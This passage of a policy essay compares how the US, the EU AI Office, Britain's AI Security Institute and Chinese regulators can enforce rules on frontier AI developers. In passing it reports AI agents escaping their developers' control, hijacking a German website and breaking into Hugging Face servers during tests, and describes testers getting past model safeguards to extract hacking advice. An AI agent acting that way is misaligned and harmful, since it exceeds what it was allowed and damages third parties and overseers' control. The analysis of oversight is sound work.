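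Powers that Congress gives an agency may also be hard to take back. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but warned that the president can now effectively use the rule-making and judicial powers Congress gave independent agencies. A president would probably veto a bill to withdraw those powers, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Legislators writing an AI law therefore have to consider whether they would trust a president they oppose with the same powers.

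The ruling leaves more room for a body that only investigates and reports. Roberts noted that the Court had earlier treated investigative and informative powers as possible aids to Congress's own work. Congress could perhaps put a model-testing office in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. Such an office could publish an awkward finding without risking its director's job, but it could not order a developer to do anything.

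Wilf-Townsend prefers outside auditors supervised by a federal agency. A president could not summarily dismiss these auditors, and they could give the public a second opinion on the government's claims about a model. Connecticut's new AI law includes a trial programme for state-approved organisations that assess AI systems.

Auditors can also be captured, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely under-reported pollution. When the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, which is much closer to Gujarat's original system than to the reformed one.

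Whether an audit is required can also depend on one official. MeriTalk reports that Davies, before moving to the White House, suspended outside cybersecurity assessments of defence contractors that were due to become compulsory on 10 November. She may have had good reasons, but an audit requirement set by Congress in law would be harder to suspend.

### How much independence is left

Security officials have no more protection from dismissal than civilian ones. Trump fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without giving a public reason. Cairncross, who had done much to increase the security agencies' role in AI testing, lost his job in November 2026. In Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials.

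| Official | Who can remove them | What *Slaughter* changed |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director | The president | Nothing |
| Commerce Secretary | The president | Nothing |
| CAISI's director | Commerce, or in practice the White House | Nothing |
| FTC commissioner | The president | The president no longer needs a cause |
| Head of the Government Accountability Office | Congress | Nothing so far |
| State attorney general | Voters or state institutions | Nothing |

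The federal bodies that could compel an AI developer to comply now differ little in their independence from the president. The Commerce Department never had much, and the FTC, the main exception, lost its protection in June.

The law a civilian regulator works under can still make it harder to misuse. A president can replace a commissioner who refuses to punish a company, but the replacement still needs evidence and reasons that will satisfy a judge. Career staff may also refuse to write a false report, and civil-service law gives most of them some protection against dismissal. *Slaughter* left open whether that protection will survive. These safeguards help little when a civilian department uses export controls, which are exempt from most court review.

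State attorneys general are now the most independent enforcers with real power over AI developers. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI in November without federal approval, and no president can fire him for it. He has political interests of his own, and states lack access to the NSA's intelligence. But a federal law that overrode state AI rules would shift enforcement work from state attorneys general to officials the president can dismiss.

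## Where the European Union, Britain and China have placed enforcement

Civilian officials in Brussels enforce the European Union's AI law. Since August 2026, they have had stronger powers over frontier developers than any American agency has under a safety law. Britain has one of the best government AI testing laboratories in the world but has given it no power over companies. In China, the lead regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, and the police and state-security ministries have their own powers.

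### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act of 2024, it supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, explains that developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

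The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents.

If the AI Office suspected Larkspur, the imaginary developer, of breaking these duties, a case could run like this:

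1. **Information.** The Commission demands documents and answers by a deadline. Larkspur can be fined for ignoring the demand or for giving a misleading answer.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, officials or independent experts test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them ask for the weights and for as much access as Larkspur's own staff have. They can also make Larkspur switch off logs that would show what they tested.
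3. **Remedy.** The Commission can require Larkspur to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Larkspur offers to fix the problem itself, the Commission can make that promise binding, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.
4. **Reply.** Before any fine, Larkspur receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them, in up to 50 pages.
5. **Fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkspur had sales of €2 billion, it could pay up to €60 million.
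6. **Appeal.** Larkspur can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the judges cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

One office therefore holds nearly all of the six powers, which no American body does. The procedure also partly addresses a problem with the FRONTIER Act, under which a company's experts might not be allowed to read the evidence against it. Larkspur could hire outside lawyers and engineers, who would normally see the Commission's documents without redactions if they promised to keep them secret. But the EU designed this procedure to protect business secrets. Larkspur's experts would have no right to see the Commission's internal papers or its correspondence with national authorities, so they might never see a tip from an intelligence service.

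In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. It needs only an initial finding that the developer broke the Act and that serious damage could follow. This power has a clearer legal basis than Commerce's export-control order in June, and Larkspur could ask the EU courts to suspend the ban. However, the implementing regulation sets no time limit on an emergency ban, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse within 45 days.

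The AI Office can enter a company's premises and interview people there only in cases about certain AI systems, such as a product that a developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For the models themselves, the article lists only information requests and evaluations. An evaluation alone might therefore miss a badly supervised test like OpenAI's.

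Staffing is another weakness. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office before enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office also has conflicting missions, since some of its other units promote European AI.

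### National security and research

The AI Act does not cover AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU has no equivalent of the NSA. If a French intelligence service tested a model for its own use, the AI Office would have no authority over the test.

This exclusion is hard to apply to a model that both hospitals and armies use. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, warned that such exclusions can be incomplete, because civilian rules for a general-purpose model also affect the military tools companies build on it. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. In 2020,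 for example, the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments made phone companies hand over data for national-security reasons.

The research exemption matters more for the incidents of summer 2026. The text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and the main model involved had no planned release.

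A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a way around this. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during a test, but that the Act does apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. This makes practical sense but fits the text poorly. The exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, and breaking into another company's servers does not obviously count as that. The Act's wording on real-world testing does not help much either, because it defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

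The Commission has a better argument. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* points out that Article 55 makes developers of the riskiest models assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in Europe, so the Commission could argue that testing those models carelessly breaks this duty. The argument is weakest for a research model that OpenAI never sold.

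### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That was at the end of July, when the Commission could not yet compel anyone, and it has since acted in stages.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
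| Late August | The AI Office sends its first binding requests, including questions about security, outside testing and monitoring |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has sent a report about its agents hijacking a German website |
| 9 October | Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies further questions about the incidents |
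| 24 November | The Commission has their replies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are likely in December or January |

The questions of 6 November show how little the Commission knew. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits the usefulness of a legal duty to report, since companies cannot report problems they have not noticed.

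Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the plans, who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This is close to the argument from Article 55. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. So by early December the Commission had not found a breach, ordered a remedy or fined either company.

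That is slower than the June export-control order, but not slow for a civilian enforcer. The FTC sent its compulsory demands in October, and California sued in November. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that a final decision could take much longer. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Developers would still learn from a decision that late how to run their next tests.

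The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Trump cannot overrule the Commission, but he can raise tariffs, which might make some European governments less keen on a large fine. The Commission has not looked only at American companies, though, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that several Chinese firms had received binding requests too.

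### Britain's AI Security Institute

By May 2026, three months before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

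Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. It also gained a team, run with the Home Office, that studies how criminals use AI. But the institute stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry.

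The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the lab's staff at about 100, some of them from the intelligence agencies. Estimates of its funding differ, probably because they cover different periods. The New York Times gave a total of £360 million, while a column in Mint's *AI oversight* gave an annual budget of about £66 million. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

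The institute's testers try to get past a model's safeguards and then tell the developer how they did it. They took about six hours to get hacking advice from one recent OpenAI model. They also work with the security agencies on new threats. Their closest partner on hacking is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

The centre publishes some of its findings on AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a report from March in which the centre tracked how well public models could attack a simulated company network. Over 18 months, the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. The report weakens the argument that a security agency has to keep all such results secret, because it gave the public a clear measure of the danger without, as far as anyone has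 shown, helping attackers.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act still treats the two bodies very differently. Anyone can use it to request information about the institute from the science ministry, although the ministry can refuse on several grounds. The Act does not cover GCHQ or the information GCHQ supplies to other public bodies, so outsiders can find out less about the institute's work the more it relies on GCHQ.

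Britain's AI Security Institute does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law, so the institute cannot compel developers to do anything. In October 2026, ministers were still "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

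For example, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. In one of ten attempts, the model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two bodies published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to finish releasing the weights, but neither had the power to make Moonshot delay the release.

Even the institute's access to American models depends on developers choosing to cooperate and the American government allowing them to share. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries lost access without warning after the June export-control order.

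### China's regulators and security ministries

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads the country's AI regulation. It began by regulating online content, and it shares its staff with the Communist Party commission on internet policy, which Xi Jinping chairs. It applies published rules to companies, but courts can review only part of its work, so it is not fully a civilian regulator.

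The other ministries' responsibilities overlap. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles telecoms, technical standards and software flaws. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, inspects companies' network security and investigates computer crime. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. Seven bodies issued China's rules on generative AI in July 2023, including the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry, but not the Ministry of State Security.

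Under these rules, a company has to register before it offers the public an AI service that could influence public opinion, which covers most chatbots. The company first tests the service itself or hires an assessor. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions. The provincial office of the CAC then reviews the results and can ask questions of its own. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under Chinese law this is a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company cannot legally launch without completing it.

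Registration mostly controls a model's output. The standard lists 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination or other people's rights. It also directs companies to watch for longer-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these. The rules do not cover research or internal use of a model that the public in China cannot access. A test like OpenAI's would therefore probably fall outside them, and it may also fall outside the AI Act.

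Published enforcement follows the same pattern. In 2024, local officials in Chongqing made an AI writing site suspend its service for 15 days because it had produced prohibited content. In the first stage of a national campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that offered face-swapping or voice-cloning without consent. None of the best-known cases involves a model that escaped its developer's control. There may have been no such incidents, or officials may not have disclosed them.

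An older case shows how civilian and security bodies work together in China. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) investigated Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after Didi sold shares in New York. Officials from the police and state-security ministries went into Didi's offices with the CAC's staff. A year later the CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). It published a long list of privacy violations but said it would not describe the violations that affected national security.

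The second case is about software flaws, which AI models now find in large numbers. Since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. That December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not promptly reported a serious flaw to the ministry. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares such reports with organisations tied to the state-security ministry. A company that follows a civilian safety rule may therefore be giving China's hackers flaws to exploit. The NSA faces a similar conflict between fixing and exploiting the flaws it learns of, but China's rule compels companies to hand over the information.

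### What Chinese courts can do

A Chinese company can sue a government body over a fine or a suspension. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, judges can cancel the decision if the main evidence is inadequate, or if officials broke procedure or exceeded their powers. These statutory grounds resemble those for American review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Chinese judges cannot hear cases about defence or foreign affairs, or strike down national regulations. The Data Security Law of 2021 also makes data-security review decisions final.

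The larger obstacle is political, because the Party oversees both the judges and the CAC, and a developer that sued its regulator would need that regulator's approval for its next product. No published judgment appears to have overturned a decision on registering an AI model.

Courts are more active in lawsuits between private parties. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan because its service had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television character. The judges relied partly on the generative AI rules to decide what care the company should have taken.

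### Comparing the three

| | European AI Office | British institute | Chinese authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Guidance under the AI Act | Voluntary advice | CAC and other ministries |
| Demand information | Yes | By agreement | Yes |
| Test or inspect | Yes, including the weights | By agreement | Yes, after the company's own tests |
| Decide on a breach | Yes | No | Yes |
| Order a remedy | Yes, up to a recall | No | Yes, including suspension |
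| Punish | Fines | No | Fines and closure; the police can also detain people |
| Overturn a decision | EU courts | Nothing binding to overturn | Courts in ordinary cases, but not security reviews |

Britain has the best public record because its institute keeps finding flaws that developers then repair. The institute is a civilian body with intelligence staff and close ties to GCHQ, which shows that a security agency need not be in charge for an enforcer to have security expertise. But it can test only the models that developers choose to show it. The Commission can insist on access, though it has not yet shown that it can use what it gets. If Britain gave its institute the Commission's powers, developers might become less open with it, and nobody can measure in advance how much.

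The AI Office is the most accountable of the three, since it has to give companies reasons for its decisions and defend them before judges it does not control. Its legitimacy is less secure outside Europe, because American companies and officials had no vote on the AI Act and could reasonably complain about the reach of European law if a fine were based on a test in California. The Commission could reduce this problem by focusing on incidents that harmed people or companies in the EU, such as the hijacked German website.

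China's system is a poor guide for Americans who argue either that a government can make AI companies obey or that security agencies will take over any regulator near them. The Communist Party directs the regulator, the police and the spies, so it matters much less in China which of them signs an order. A Chinese developer may also comply because its executives fear detention, in which case Congress could learn nothing from its compliance about how well the registration rules work. Outsiders also cannot judge the results, because no independent press or auditor can check how many dangerous models Chinese officials have stopped or missed.
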